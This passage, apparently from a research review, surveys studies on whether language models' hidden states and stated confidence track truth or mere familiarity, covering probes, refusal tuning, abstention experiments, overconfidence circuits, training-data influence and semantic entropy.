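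JS(P, Q) = ½ Σ P ln(P/M) + ½ Σ Q ln(Q/M), where M = (P + Q)/2

P and Q are the two sets of probabilities, and the sums run over all possible tokens. If blocking the name cuts the probability of "Chicago" from 0.9 to 0.1, and we count all other answers as one, the divergence is 0.37. If the probability only falls from 0.20 to 0.15, the divergence is 0.002. Cheang and colleagues called a wrong answer associated if its divergence exceeded the average for correct answers, and unassociated otherwise.

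LLaMA gave 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated hallucinations and 7,381 unassociated ones. Associated hallucinations made up 16% of its errors, but that share depended heavily on how well known the person in the question was. For the people with the fewest Wikipedia page views, 94% of answers were unassociated hallucinations and 1% were associated ones. For the people with the most, the figures were 34% and 14%, so associated hallucinations made up nearly a third of the errors. Users who ask mostly about well-known people can expect a similar mix.

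Inside the model, associated errors look like correct answers. In both cases, attention carries a lot of information from the name to the point where the answer begins, and the hidden states there differ widely from one person to the next. In one late layer, the average cosine similarity between these states was about 0.2, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. For unassociated errors, it was about 0.5. In those cases, little information arrives from the name, so the hidden states mostly reflect the wording that the questions share.

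Cheang and colleagues then tested how well different signals separate wrong answers from right ones. For signals inside the model, they used a *probe*, a small classifier that predicts a property from hidden states or attention. They trained each probe on 1,000 correct answers and 1,000 errors of one kind. The table gives the AUROC for LLaMA.

| Signal | Unassociated errors | Associated errors |
|---|---|---|
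| Hidden state at the last token before the answer | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| Attention to the person's name | 0.92 | 0.58 |
| Hidden state at the person's name | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| Wikipedia page views | 0.87 | 0.48 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| Agreement among five sampled answers | 0.84 | 0.62 |

Every signal does well on unassociated errors. But page views alone reach 0.87, so someone without access to the model's internals could do nearly as well by looking up how famous the person is. On associated errors, page views and answer probability are no better than chance. Mistral gave similar results, with the last-token probe scoring 0.92 on unassociated errors and 0.63 on associated ones.

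Cheang and colleagues class errors as associated because they depend on the name as much as correct answers do, so the two are bound to look alike in that respect. A probe can still use any other difference between them, so the sorting does not guarantee this outcome. If the hidden state also contained a strong signal of truth, training on 1,000 associated errors and 1,000 correct answers should have let the probe tell them apart.

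An AUROC of 0.69 is above chance, so the probe may have detected a weak signal of truth. It could also have detected something that merely correlates with correct answers, such as the type of question. If LLaMA is right more often about spouses than about birth dates, a probe could beat chance by detecting which of the two the question asked for.

### Teaching a model to refuse each kind of error

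The same difference limits *refusal tuning*, in which developers fine-tune a model to decline questions it would get wrong. Cheang and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA to refuse 1,000 questions that had produced unassociated errors and to repeat its original answers to 1,000 questions it had answered correctly.

On new questions, the tuned model refused 82% of those that had led to unassociated errors, but only 28% of those that had led to associated errors and 29.5% of those it had previously got right. The last two rates are practically the same, differing by three refusals out of 200 questions each. The model had learned to refuse when it had little to draw on about a person, but it was no more likely to refuse a familiar question it would get wrong than one it would get right.

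Training on associated errors also worked poorly. The model then refused 33% of new questions that had led to associated errors and 23.5% of those that had led to unassociated errors. Cheang and colleagues think this is because the hidden states behind associated errors vary too much to share a pattern that a model could learn to use as a signal to refuse.

### Signals from the question and from the answer

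Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Two Pathways to Truthfulness*, take a more favourable view of internal signals. They studied 12 open models, with 1 to 70 billion parameters, on four sets of general-knowledge questions. For each model, they trained probes to predict whether an answer was correct, using the hidden states at the answer's key words. For the question "What is the capital of South Carolina?", the key word is "Columbia".

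Next they blocked attention to the key words of the question, "capital" and "South Carolina", in every layer up to the one that the probe reads. If the probe's prediction changed, they called its signal *question-anchored*, because it depended on information from the question. If the prediction stayed the same, they called the signal *answer-anchored*. Blocking attention to randomly chosen words of the question made almost no difference.

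Two further tests supported the division. In one, Luo and colleagues replaced the subject of the question with the subject of another question, which should make a correct answer look wrong. Question-anchored verdicts changed much more often than answer-anchored ones. In the other, they removed the question and ran the model on its answer alone. The answer-anchored verdicts hardly changed, so the probe must have relied on something in the answer itself. The researchers don't identify what that is, but it may be that some answers, such as very common names, are typical of guesses.

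Question-anchored signals were more common for popular entities, and answer-anchored signals for obscure ones. Answers with question-anchored signals were also right more often, but part of that difference may come from how the answers were sorted. If blocking the question makes the probe more likely to label any answer wrong, then most of the labels that change will be ones that started as "right".

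Luo and colleagues also trained a probe on the normal hidden states, with nothing blocked, to identify which pathway the model was using. Its AUROC ranged from 0.75 to 0.93 across the three models for which they give figures. This shows only that the hidden states contain the information, not that the model uses it when it answers, although they describe the result as self-awareness.

An outside detector can still use this information. The researchers adjusted the attention between answer and question according to the predicted pathway, then applied a probe. For Llama-3-8B, this raised the AUROC for detecting wrong answers from 0.89 to 0.94 on PopQA and from 0.70 to 0.79 on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries.

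### Where the two studies agree and differ

Both studies find that a model draws heavily on the question when it answers about well-known entities and much less for obscure ones, and that a probe can detect this difference. A person deciding whether to check an answer could use the probe's output as a rough sign of whether the answer is grounded.

They disagree about what the detectors are picking up. Luo and colleagues treat both pathways as ways of encoding truthfulness, while Cheang and colleagues think that the signal shows whether the model is recalling something, true or false. The high scores in *Two Pathways to Truthfulness* don't settle this, because they cover all errors together. Consider a detector with an AUROC of 0.93 on unassociated errors and 0.69 on associated ones. If the errors come in the same proportions as LLaMA's, its overall score is

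0.84 × 0.93 + 0.16 × 0.69 = 0.89

That matches the ordinary probe's score on PopQA. A detector can therefore score well overall and still be poor at catching errors about familiar subjects.

The studies also used hidden states from different points, Cheang and colleagues from before the answer began and Luo and colleagues from the answer itself. Once a model has written "Chicago", it could in principle compare that answer with other things it has learned about Obama's birth, so signals at the answer might contain more information about truth. Testing this would require sorting errors as Cheang and colleagues did and then applying probes at the answer.

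### Whether a model's own hidden states are special

A probe that predicts a model's errors may be measuring the difficulty of the question, which has little to do with the model's private state. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) tested this by trying to predict one model's success from another model's hidden states. They used Qwen-2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B on three sets of factual questions and two sets of mathematics problems. All the probes used hidden states from the question alone, before any answer.

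On the full sets of questions, a model's own hidden states did not consistently predict whether it would be right better than another model's did. Gemma's hidden states often made better predictions about Qwen and Llama than those models' own. The researchers suspected this was because the models tend to succeed and fail on the same questions. Any two of them were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions, so a probe that predicts Gemma's success will usually predict Llama's too.

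They then looked only at questions where one model was right and the other wrong. On factual questions, the probe on the model's own hidden states now came out ahead for every model and dataset. The advantage was about 5%, but this is a share of the room for improvement:

share of gap closed = (own AUROC − other AUROC) / (1 − other AUROC)

The advantage in AUROC was mostly between 0.02 and 0.03. Gemma had one of the larger advantages on TriviaQA, in a version of the test that added a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. Its gain of 0.034 closed 6.8% of the gap, which implies that the AUROC rose from about 0.50 to about 0.53. These figures are averages over layers, and the best single layers did better. Still, when models disagree, a model's own hidden states before the answer give only a little more information about whether it will be right.

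The advantage was absent in the early layers and grew in the later ones. This fits the idea that the advantage comes from memory, since models store different facts and retrieve them as the computation proceeds. There was no advantage in mathematics, and on one of the two problem sets the other models' hidden states predicted better in most layers. Ashuach and colleagues conclude that success in mathematics depends on the structure of the problem, which any capable model can represent. When they stripped the factual questions down to names and nouns, the probes kept much of their accuracy, which again suggests that the probes rely heavily on how familiar the subject is.

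Kazei similarly compared a probe on the hidden state with a classifier that saw only features of the question, such as its words, topic and expected difficulty. For Qwen3-1.7B on the 784 questions, the probe predicted correctness at most about 3 percentage points better than the classifier. Llama 3.2 3B was an exception. On balanced samples from PopQA and TriviaQA, its probe beat the classifier by 21 to 25 points, and it kept about 81% of that advantage on a dataset it hadn't been trained on. Kazei notes that Meta trained the Llama 3 models to refuse questions they would otherwise answer confidently and wrongly, and that the published reports on Qwen3 and Gemma describe nothing similar. So post-training may be able to strengthen the signal. But Kazei didn't separate associated from unassociated errors, so Llama's probe could be detecting familiarity unusually well.

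*Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) also objects that a strong probe doesn't show that hidden states add anything to signals already in the output, such as token probabilities. It argues that researchers should first combine several output signals and then measure what the hidden states add.

### How unfamiliar statements affect judgments of truth

Familiarity also affects how stable a model's judgments of true statements are. In *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025) asked 21 open models whether statements such as "The city of Surat is located in India" were true, then asked again after a list of 100 statements that were neither true nor false about the real world. Some lists came from well-known fiction, such as "The city of Bikini Bottom is located in the Pacific Ocean". Others used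 invented names, such as "The city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates".

The researchers counted the true statements that each model accepted before the list but not after it. For statements about cities, the median model stopped accepting 27% of them after the fictional list and just over half after the invented ones. For word definitions, it stopped accepting 34% after the fictional list and 49% or 67% after the invented ones, depending on how the researchers made up the words. When they grouped the dropped statements by theme, they found that rare or obscure concepts were a recurring theme in 15 of the 21 models.

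Unfamiliar material therefore disturbs a model's judgment of truth more easily than familiar material does, but the study by Dies and colleagues doesn't establish why. A hundred sentences of made-up words may lead the model to treat the whole exercise as nonsense. The researchers also had no access to the training data, so they inferred familiarity from how well known the fiction was and from token probabilities.

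In a second version of the test, they retrained a probe with the fictional or invented statements relabelled as true, and checked what share of real truths it then rejected. The share stayed below 8% in every case. This version changed only the probe's labels and left the hidden states the same, so the result is not evidence that the hidden states are stable while the model's replies are not.

### How far the evidence supports a separate signal for truth

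Other researchers report much stronger signals of truth. Aiersilan (2026), in *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs*, trained probes on three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, using four hallucination benchmarks. Linear probes did almost as well as more flexible ones, and the difference in AUROC rarely exceeded 0.01. Aiersilan takes this as evidence of an approximately linear truthfulness signal in the hidden states.

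True statements also tend to be familiar. When Dies and colleagues ranked their statements by the probability that models gave to the key words, true statements came first on average, followed by false, fictional and invented ones. A probe trained on true and false statements can therefore score well by detecting familiarity. Aiersilan's evaluation also uses texts with paired labels, one true and one hallucinated, and a probe might detect differences in how people or software wrote the two. A test has to hold familiarity roughly constant to isolate truth, as the comparison between associated errors and correct answers does. The best probe's score fell from 0.93 to 0.69 in that comparison.

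So the inference holds for short factual questions, but "familiarity" can mean two things. It can mean that a name appeared often in training, as with Karpathy, or that the model learned strong associations with the name, as with Obama and Chicago. Neither means that the training data supports the answer. Many training documents may mention both Obama and Chicago without any of them giving Chicago as his birthplace. The internal signal is then high even though the answer has almost no support.

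Most of these results come from open models with fewer than 10 billion parameters. Luo and colleagues included models with up to 70 billion and found the same two pathways, and Ashuach and colleagues found broadly the same pattern in the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. The only commercial model in these studies is Claude 3.5 Haiku, from 2024. Anthropic's researchers conjectured that more advanced models might have more sophisticated ways of tracking their own knowledge, but outsiders can't check this for closed models because probes need access to the hidden states.

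The questions are also narrow, nearly all asking for a single name, date or place. Cheang and colleagues warn that their findings may not extend to long answers or to models that reason before answering. Answers that a model must work out are a larger gap, because a model can fail at a familiar kind of task, such as multiplying fifteen-digit numbers. The mathematics results in *Masked by Consensus* suggest that a probe can predict some of these failures from the problem itself, and that a probe using another model's hidden states can predict them just as well.

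## How a stated confidence is produced

When a user asks a model how sure it is, it produces a reply such as "90%" by predicting tokens, as it does all its text. The prediction may draw on information about the particular answer, or it may repeat a figure that often follows such requests. Results from small models give some reason to suspect repetition. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that instruction-tuned models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, when asked simply for a percentage, state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they are right. In *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition* (2026), the correlation between stated confidence and accuracy was only 0.04 before the researchers trained the models to predict their own accuracy.

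Some larger models do better. Gemma 3 27B rated its answers to 7,858 TriviaQA questions with an ECE of 0.12 and an AUROC of 0.71, so its ratings contained information about which answers were right. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (2026), Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues at Google DeepMind, which develops Gemma, traced where those ratings come from.

### Stored while answering, or worked out on request

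The study compares two hypotheses. Under the *just-in-time* hypothesis, the model computes its confidence only when asked, by assessing the question and answer afresh. Under the *cached retrieval* hypothesis, it computes its confidence as it finishes the answer, stores it in its hidden states and retrieves it when asked.

The researchers first collected Gemma's answers. In a new prompt, they showed the model each question with the answer it had given and asked it to choose one of ten phrases, ranging from "No chance" (0–10%) to "Almost certain" (90–100%), without explaining its choice. The prompt ended with "Confidence:".

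The two positions that matter in this prompt are the line break right after the answer and the final colon, where the model produces its rating. Attention only covers earlier text, so the hidden state at the line break can't contain anything about the request for a rating, which comes later. If that state already controls the rating, the model must have computed something like confidence before the request. However, the prompt opens with a statement that the model will see an answer it gave earlier, which may hint that an assessment will follow.

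### Tests on Gemma's hidden states

The researchers began with steering. They took the difference between the average hidden states in high-confidence and low-confidence cases, then added or subtracted multiples of it while the model processed other questions. Both hypotheses predict that steering at the colon will change the rating. Only cached retrieval predicts that steering at the line break will also change it, and in earlier layers.

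Steering had the most effect in layers 21–25 (of 62) at the line break and in layers 30–35 at the colon. It had no effect at the token after the line break.

The next test, *patching*, checks whether one position holds enough information to restore a lost rating. The researchers replaced the representations of the answer's tokens with averages from 100 other cases, which made the model give its lowest rating. They then put back the original hidden state at one position in one layer. Restoring the line break brought back part of the lost confidence, with the largest effect at layer 25. Restoring the colon brought back nearly all of it, but only after layer 30, which is unsurprising because the model converts the colon's final hidden state directly into the rating.

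The hidden state at the line break carries a level of confidence that can be separated from the particular answer. To test whether it only held a copy of the answer for later layers to assess, the researchers moved the state from one question to another. A state from a low-confidence case lowered the rating of a high-confidence answer, and a state from a high-confidence case raised the rating of a low-confidence one. Swaps between questions with similar ratings caused some disruption but no such shift. The state may still not contain an estimate of whether the answer is true, since a signal of how familiar the subject is could transfer between questions in the same way.

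Finally, the researchers blocked attention between chosen positions to find the route the information takes. When the colon couldn't attend to the question or answer, about 10% of ratings changed, no more than in a control test, which counts against the just-in-time hypothesis. Blocking the colon's attention to the line break also made no difference at first, perhaps because the information could travel through the hundred or more tokens of instructions in between.

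The researchers therefore switched to a very short prompt that asked for a digit from 0 to 9. Stopping the line break from attending to the answer changed about 20% of ratings, in layers 22–28. Stopping the colon from attending to the line break changed about 21%, with the largest effect around layers 30–36. So the information passes from the answer to the line break and then to the colon.

Cached retrieval can't be the only route, because even the strongest block left nearly four in five ratings unchanged. Kumaran and colleagues call it the dominant route. They found the same pattern with a 0–100 scale, with mathematics and multiple-choice questions, and in Qwen 2.5 7B. Magistral Small, a model that writes out its reasoning, gave similar results in the patching and swap tests, but disrupting the position after its answer had less effect, apparently because the reasoning text also carried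 information about confidence.

### What the stored signal adds to token probabilities

The probabilities of the tokens in an answer explain only a small part of the confidence Gemma states in it. Kumaran and colleagues summarised those probabilities in six ways, including their average over the answer. Together, the six measures explained only 10% of the variation in Gemma's ratings. The hidden state at the line break explained a further 38%.

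Experiments on the position just before the answer gave similar evidence. The hidden state there produces the answer's first token, so if stated confidence were a simple readout of token probabilities, it should depend on that state. Steering, patching and disrupting the position all left stated confidence unchanged. The researchers conclude that it reflects a separate and richer evaluation of how well the answer fits the question.

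The "richer" information behind Gemma's stated confidence, whatever it is, changes the rating a good deal but doesn't make it a better guide to which answers are right. The stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.71, compared with 0.75 for the average token probability.

### Confidence and the decision to abstain

A stated confidence could also reflect whether the model would stand by its answer. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (*Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2026), Kumaran, Daw and colleagues studied how a model's confidence relates to whether it abstains from answering. They converted 1,000 questions from SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts, to four-option multiple choice. They ran their main analysis on OpenAI's GPT-4o and further tests on Gemma 3 27B, a DeepSeek model and a Qwen model.

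The experiment had four phases:

1. The model chose an answer, with no option to abstain. The researchers recorded the probability it gave to its choice, which they had calibrated on separate questions, and also asked for a confidence rating.
2. The model answered the same questions with a fifth option, abstaining. The prompt warned that some questions might have no correct answer, although all of them did.
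3. The researchers steered Gemma's hidden states towards higher or lower confidence.
4. They told the model to answer only if its confidence exceeded a given threshold, which they varied from 0 to 100%.

In the second phase, GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of questions. Its accuracy was 69.1% on those it answered, compared with 63.7% when it had to answer everything. The researchers modelled the chance of abstaining as

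P(abstain) = σ(β₀ + β₁ × confidence + β₂ × difficulty)

Confidence is the calibrated probability from the first phase, difficulty is how often GPT-4o got the question right over 20 runs, and σ is an S-shaped function that equals one half at zero. The model therefore abstains half the time when the sum in brackets is zero, and the confidence at which this happens, about 77% for GPT-4o, acts as an implicit threshold. The abstention rate falls gradually as confidence rises past that point. With the fitted slope, the model would abstain about 73% of the time at 57% confidence and about 27% at 97%.

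Confidence was a far better predictor of abstention than difficulty, the wording of the question or how easily a search could find relevant information. Still, it left much of the behaviour unexplained. A statistical model that used only confidence had a pseudo-R² of 0.11, on a scale from 0 to 1 that measures how well the model fits the data.

In the third phase, Gemma abstained on 28.2% of questions without steering, 66.5% with the strongest push towards low confidence, and 7.0% with the strongest push towards high confidence. Kumaran and colleagues treat this as causal evidence that confidence drives abstention, and estimate that two thirds of the effect came from shifting the model's confidence from the abstention option to the real answers.

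The way they built the steering direction weakens that conclusion. They compared cases in which the model strongly preferred its best answer to abstaining with cases in which the preference was slight. Adding that difference may directly change the preference for abstaining without changing any separate judgment of how likely the answer is to be right. The accuracy figures also suggest the added abstentions were not well chosen. Gemma was right on 59.2% of the questions it still answered under the low-confidence push and 53.7% under the high-confidence push, a small difference given how many more questions it declined under the low-confidence push.

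In the fourth phase, GPT-4o followed the instructions only loosely. On average, it was equally likely to answer or abstain when

threshold = 1.80 × confidence − 97.6

with both in per cent. At 80% confidence, this gives a threshold of 46%. A model that followed the instruction exactly would always answer at that threshold, but GPT-4o abstained half the time.

Stated confidence also predicted abstention in the second and fourth phases, in all four models, even after the researchers accounted for the calibrated probabilities. But it separated right answers from wrong ones less well than those probabilities did, and the two measures correlated at only about 0.3 to 0.4. Stated confidence therefore helps predict whether the model will answer but adds little information about whether the answer is right.

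### Confidence as readiness to commit

*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) examined that extra component in eight models. Each model first answered a question and rated its confidence, with no mention of abstention. Later, it saw its answer again and decided whether to show it to an imaginary user or say "I don't know".

The analysis compares two AUROC values for the same confidence ratings, one for separating answers the model kept from those it withheld, and one for separating right answers from wrong ones:

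gap = AUROC for the decision − AUROC for correctness

The average gap was 0.16 across 46 combinations of model, question set, prompt and rating scale. For token probabilities, the average gap was not significantly different from zero.

A positive gap can arise even if confidence only estimates whether an answer is right. Suppose a model's rating is a noisy estimate of correctness, and the model abstains whenever the rating falls below a cutoff. The rating will then predict the decision almost perfectly but correctness only roughly. To rule this out, Kumaran removed the part of the rating that token probability could predict and tested the remainder. If the remainder were further evidence about correctness, it should separate right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC above 0.5. In the four models that answered without written reasoning, its median AUROC was 0.64 for predicting the later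 decision and 0.49 for predicting correctness, which is no better than chance.

This is a problem for the claim that stated confidence reflects a richer evaluation of answer quality. Stated confidence does contain information that token probability lacks, but in these tests that information concerned what the model would do with its answer. A probe of Gemma 4 31B's hidden state just after the answer supports this reading. It predicted the later decision with an AUROC of 0.94, but correctness with only 0.66.

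The evidence is weaker for the four models that reason in writing. They also had a gap between decisions and correctness, but the token probabilities at their final answer were a poor measure of the evidence for that answer, because the uncertainty is spread over the reasoning. Stated confidence predicted correctness better than token probability did in four of the seven comparisons where both were available. In these models, stated confidence may still carry some information about truth after the effect of token probability is subtracted.

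### Components that push confidence up

If stated confidence partly tracks commitment, a model should rate an answer highly because it gave that answer. In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) looked for parts of the network that produce this effect. They had instruction-tuned Qwen and Llama models with 3 billion parameters answer a question and then rate their confidence from 0 to 99.

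For each wrong answer, the researchers made a second version of the conversation with the correct answer in its place. They then measured how likely the model was to state high confidence numbers, such as 90, rather than low ones, such as 10. In many cases, the correct answer made the model less confident. They focused on those cases and traced which connections between the network's components accounted for the drop.

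A small group of components, mostly in the middle and late layers, produced most of the preference for high numbers. Removing 3,000 connections, less than 1% of the total, eliminated 74% to 79% of that preference. The components were largely the same across subjects. In the Qwen model, eight of the ten most important components for PopQA were also among the top ten for two other question sets.

A control experiment suggests what these components respond to. The researchers took wrong answers, such as the model's claim that the politician Henry Feilden was an architect, replaced them with four kinds of alternative, and measured the change in preference for high numbers.

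| Replacement for the model's answer | Example | Change in preference |
|---|---|---|
| The correct answer | Politician | −8.50 |
| The correct answer in other words | Political leader | −8.24 |
| A plausible wrong answer | Priest | −7.71 |
| An unrelated phrase | Board game | −8.68 |

All four lowered confidence by a similar amount, mostly through the same components. In these cases the model favoured the answer it had given, and whether the replacement was true made almost no difference.

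Zhao and colleagues had selected cases in which the correct answer lowered confidence, so the cases were not typical. They also analysed cases in which it raised confidence, and found that none of the top ten components were the same. A model may therefore have both a part that favours its own answer and a part that responds to a better one. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) isolates the effect of authorship more directly by presenting the same answer as either the assistant's or the user's.

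Zhao and colleagues improved calibration by weakening the components that inflate confidence. On PopQA, the Qwen model's ECE fell from 0.49 to 0.11 and the Llama model's from 0.57 to 0.02. But lowering confidence overall can reduce ECE without making a model better at separating right answers from wrong ones. They also tried Platt scaling, which adjusts the stated confidences afterward with a simple fitted formula and normally leaves their order unchanged. It brought the Llama model's ECE down to 0.01.

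*Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026) finds that Qwen3-4B asserts its answers by default, and that uncertainty features sometimes override this and produce words such as "perhaps". Anthropic found the opposite default, refusal, in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Qwen3-4B was more overconfident when it gave its confidence as a number than when it expressed it in words or chose whether to abstain.

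### Separate directions for accuracy and stated confidence

Another explanation for overconfidence, which Miao and Ungar (2026) argue for in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, is that a model contains a good estimate of its own accuracy but doesn't use it when it states its confidence as a number. They tested Llama, Qwen and Mistral models with 7 to 8 billion parameters.

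In one condition, the model only answered questions, and a probe on its hidden state predicted how often it would get each question right over 50 attempts. For Qwen2.5-7B, the predictions had a correlation of 0.80 with the actual rates. In another condition, the model only rated its confidence, and a separate probe predicted the rating. Each probe uses one direction in the hidden state, and the two directions were almost perpendicular, with a cosine similarity below 0.04 in every layer.

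Perpendicular directions can still give correlated readings, however. If w and v are the two directions and Σ describes how the entries of the hidden state vary together across questions, the correlation between the readings is

correlation = wᵀΣv / √(wᵀΣw × vᵀΣv)

Suppose one probe reads only the first entry of the hidden state and the other reads only the second. Their cosine similarity is zero, but if the two entries have a correlation of 0.7, the probes' readings do too. A cosine similarity of zero by itself therefore doesn't show that stated confidence is unrelated to accuracy.

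The timing also differs from the Gemma experiments. Miao and Ungar asked the model to rate its chances of answering correctly before it had answered, and told it not to solve the problem. These ratings are forecasts, whereas the stored signal in Gemma appears only once there is an answer to assess. A model could make poor forecasts and still give useful ratings after answering.

Miao and Ungar compared the direction in the model's hidden state that separates high from low confidence with the one that separates high from low accuracy. Their cosine similarity reached 0.26 with a prompt for a confidence rating alone, but fell as low as −0.63 with a prompt for both a rating and a solution. The researchers call this "reasoning contamination", but the joint prompt put the rating first, and they describe reading the hidden state before the model had written anything. The reversal must come from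 the wording of the task or the expectation of having to solve it, rather than from reasoning already written.

They also corrected the ratings by steering the model, on each question, until its stated confidence matched the accuracy probe's estimate. On a set of mathematics problems, this reduced ECE from 0.15 to 0.04 for Llama, from 0.35 to 0.03 for Mistral and from 0.36 to 0.11 for Qwen. The hidden state therefore contained enough information for a much better rating. But the researchers had trained the probe on the model's record of right and wrong answers, so the result doesn't show that the model could have used this information unaided.

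### Tracing confidence back to the training text

The experiments so far examined the model's internals, but researchers can also study which training documents shape its stated confidence. If a model gives a confidence of 0.95 on a question about Alcatraz, that number may reflect documents about Alcatraz or documents in which people state probabilities. Xia, Schoenegger and Roth (2026) developed a method, TracVC, to compare the influence of these two kinds of document in *Influential Training Data Retrieval for Explaining Verbalized Confidence of LLMs*.

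Xia and colleagues applied the method mainly to three OLMo models, using 4,817 questions from five sets. For each question, the model gave an answer and then a probability between 0.0 and 1.0 that the answer was correct. They retrieved ten training examples that shared words with the question and answer, and ten that shared words with the confidence request and the stated number. They did this separately for pretraining and post-training data.

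For every example d, they then estimated its influence from the gradients of the training penalty:

influence(d) = cos(∇loss(d), ∇loss(question, answer, request, confidence))

An example has high influence if learning it would also make the exchange more probable, as in the method Ruis and colleagues used. This estimate takes less compute because it omits their correction for sensitivity and uses only the numbers that represent each token as it enters the model.

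Ten examples of each kind make 100 pairs per question. Xia and colleagues counted how often the content example had more influence than the confidence example, and how often it had less. They call the ratio of these counts *content groundness*:

ratio = wins for content examples / wins for confidence examples

A ratio r means that content examples won a share r / (1 + r) of the comparisons that were not ties. The table gives each model's ratio, with that share in brackets.

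| Model | Pretraining examples | Post-training examples | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-13B | 0.75 (43%) | 0.80 (44%) | 0.78 (44%) |
| OLMo2-7B | 1.12 (53%) | 1.72 (63%) | 1.42 (59%) |
| OLMo-7B | 1.11 (53%) | 1.22 (55%) | 1.16 (54%) |

Xia and colleagues conclude that OLMo2-13B may have learned to imitate expressions of certainty without learning when they are justified. However, the shares are not far from half, and even in this model content examples won more than four in ten comparisons. Xia and colleagues also say that larger models are not more grounded in content, but only one of the three models had more than 7 billion parameters.

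A more basic problem with the method is that the influence formula covers the whole exchange, and the stated confidence is only a few tokens of it. When the researchers removed the stated confidence and repeated the calculation, the ratio fell only from 0.78 to 0.75 for OLMo2-13B and from 1.42 to 1.41 for OLMo2-7B. They take this as a sign that the method is robust, but it also means that the ratio does little to explain why a model stated 0.95 instead of 0.60.

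Retrieval by shared words adds further error because it can miss a relevant document that uses different terms and pick up an irrelevant one that happens to contain the word "confidence". A single document may also belong in both groups. Influence scores for individual documents are noisy, and earlier research found that they sometimes poorly predict what would happen if a model were retrained without a document. Xia and colleagues therefore compare totals over many pairs.

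The result also depends on how the scores are summarized. In more than half of the cases for OLMo2-13B, the single most influential example was about confidence. But when the researchers averaged the scores of each group of ten, the content examples scored higher.

A model's ratio on a question set also had no statistically significant link to its accuracy on that set. In OLMo2-13B, the ratio was higher for questions the model answered correctly than for those it got wrong, but this didn't hold for the smaller OLMo models. So even if the ratio measures what shapes stated confidence, a high value is not yet a reason to trust an answer.

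### Self-assessment, imitation and grounding

Self-assessment and imitation are compatible explanations. A model has to learn from text which numbers and phrases people use to express certainty, but it could still choose among them using a signal about the answer it has just given. The swap experiments are good evidence of such a signal in Gemma, because changing one hidden state changed the rating while the question and answer stayed the same. This direct intervention makes them stronger evidence for self-assessment than TracVC is for imitation.

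It is less clear what the model assesses. The signal overlaps with correctness, since Gemma's AUROC would otherwise have been 0.5, but much of it concerns whether the model will stand by its answer. A tendency to give high numbers then raises the stated confidence, especially in small models. On present evidence, stated confidence combines this signal with that tendency, in proportions that probably differ between models.

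Neither kind of evidence shows that a model's stated confidence reflects how well its training text supported the answer. None of the experiments on hidden states varied that support. If a model wrongly says that Barack Obama was born in Chicago, the strong link between Obama and Chicago could produce both a high confidence signal in the hidden states and a high stated confidence.

A high content groundness ratio means that documents on the topic had more influence than documents about confidence. It doesn't mean that they agreed with the answer, or that the model's confidence would have been lower without them. TracVC may count a document as content because it shares words with the question and answer, whether it says that Obama was born in Honolulu or only that he worked in Chicago.

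To test whether a model's stated confidence is grounded in its training data, researchers would have to change that data. Kandpal and colleagues retrained a model without the documents relevant to a sample of questions and measured its accuracy. Repeating the experiment with confidence ratings would show whether the model becomes less sure of an answer when the documents supporting it are removed.

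## Estimating grounding without asking the model

A user who distrusts a model's stated confidence can ask the same question again. If the model has little information about the subject, its answer may change, as the invented birthdays for Adam Kalai did. Someone with access to the hidden states can measure how far those for a new answer are from those for answers known to be good. Both methods measure grounding indirectly, so other things can look like grounding.

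### Sampling an answer several times

Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, set out to catch *confabulations*. These are wrong answers that are also arbitrary, in that they change with irrelevant details such as the random draw that picks each token. Their method has the model answer a question ten times. A second model then groups the answers by meaning, putting two together if each implies the other in the context of the question. "Florence" and "Dante was born in Florence" go in the same group. The *semantic entropy* is

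SE = −Σ p(c) ln p(c)

where p(c) is the probability of meaning c, estimated from the token probabilities of the answers in its group. When those aren't available, as with some closed models, the share of the samples in each group works about as well.

Suppose that six of ten replies to "In what city was Dante born?" mean Florence, three mean Rome and one means Ravenna. Then

SE = −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.90

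Ten replies that all mean the same thing would score 0, and ten that each mean something different would score 2.30. Without the grouping step, ten different wordings of "Florence" would also score 2.30.

Across 30 combinations of model and question set, semantic entropy separated right answers from wrong ones with an average AUROC of 0.79. Entropy computed without grouping answers by meaning and a probe on the final hidden state each reached 0.69. Semantic entropy also works on longer text if software first splits the passage into separate claims and writes questions that each claim would answer.

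The grouping can be wrong. For example, Llama 2 dated the launch of a British television service sometimes to "1998" and sometimes to "1 October 1998", and the method treated this as disagreement. Ten samples also give only a rough estimate of how often the model gives each answer. If a model gives a different answer 10% of the time, there is a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) that it won't appear in ten samples.

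### Calibration over meanings

The share of answers in the largest group can serve as a confidence score, so the score for Florence is 60%. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) tested whether such scores are calibrated. They sampled 50 answers per question in more than 650 experiments, covering models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters and four sets of trivia and mathematics questions. Base models, even the smallest, were nearly always well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence.

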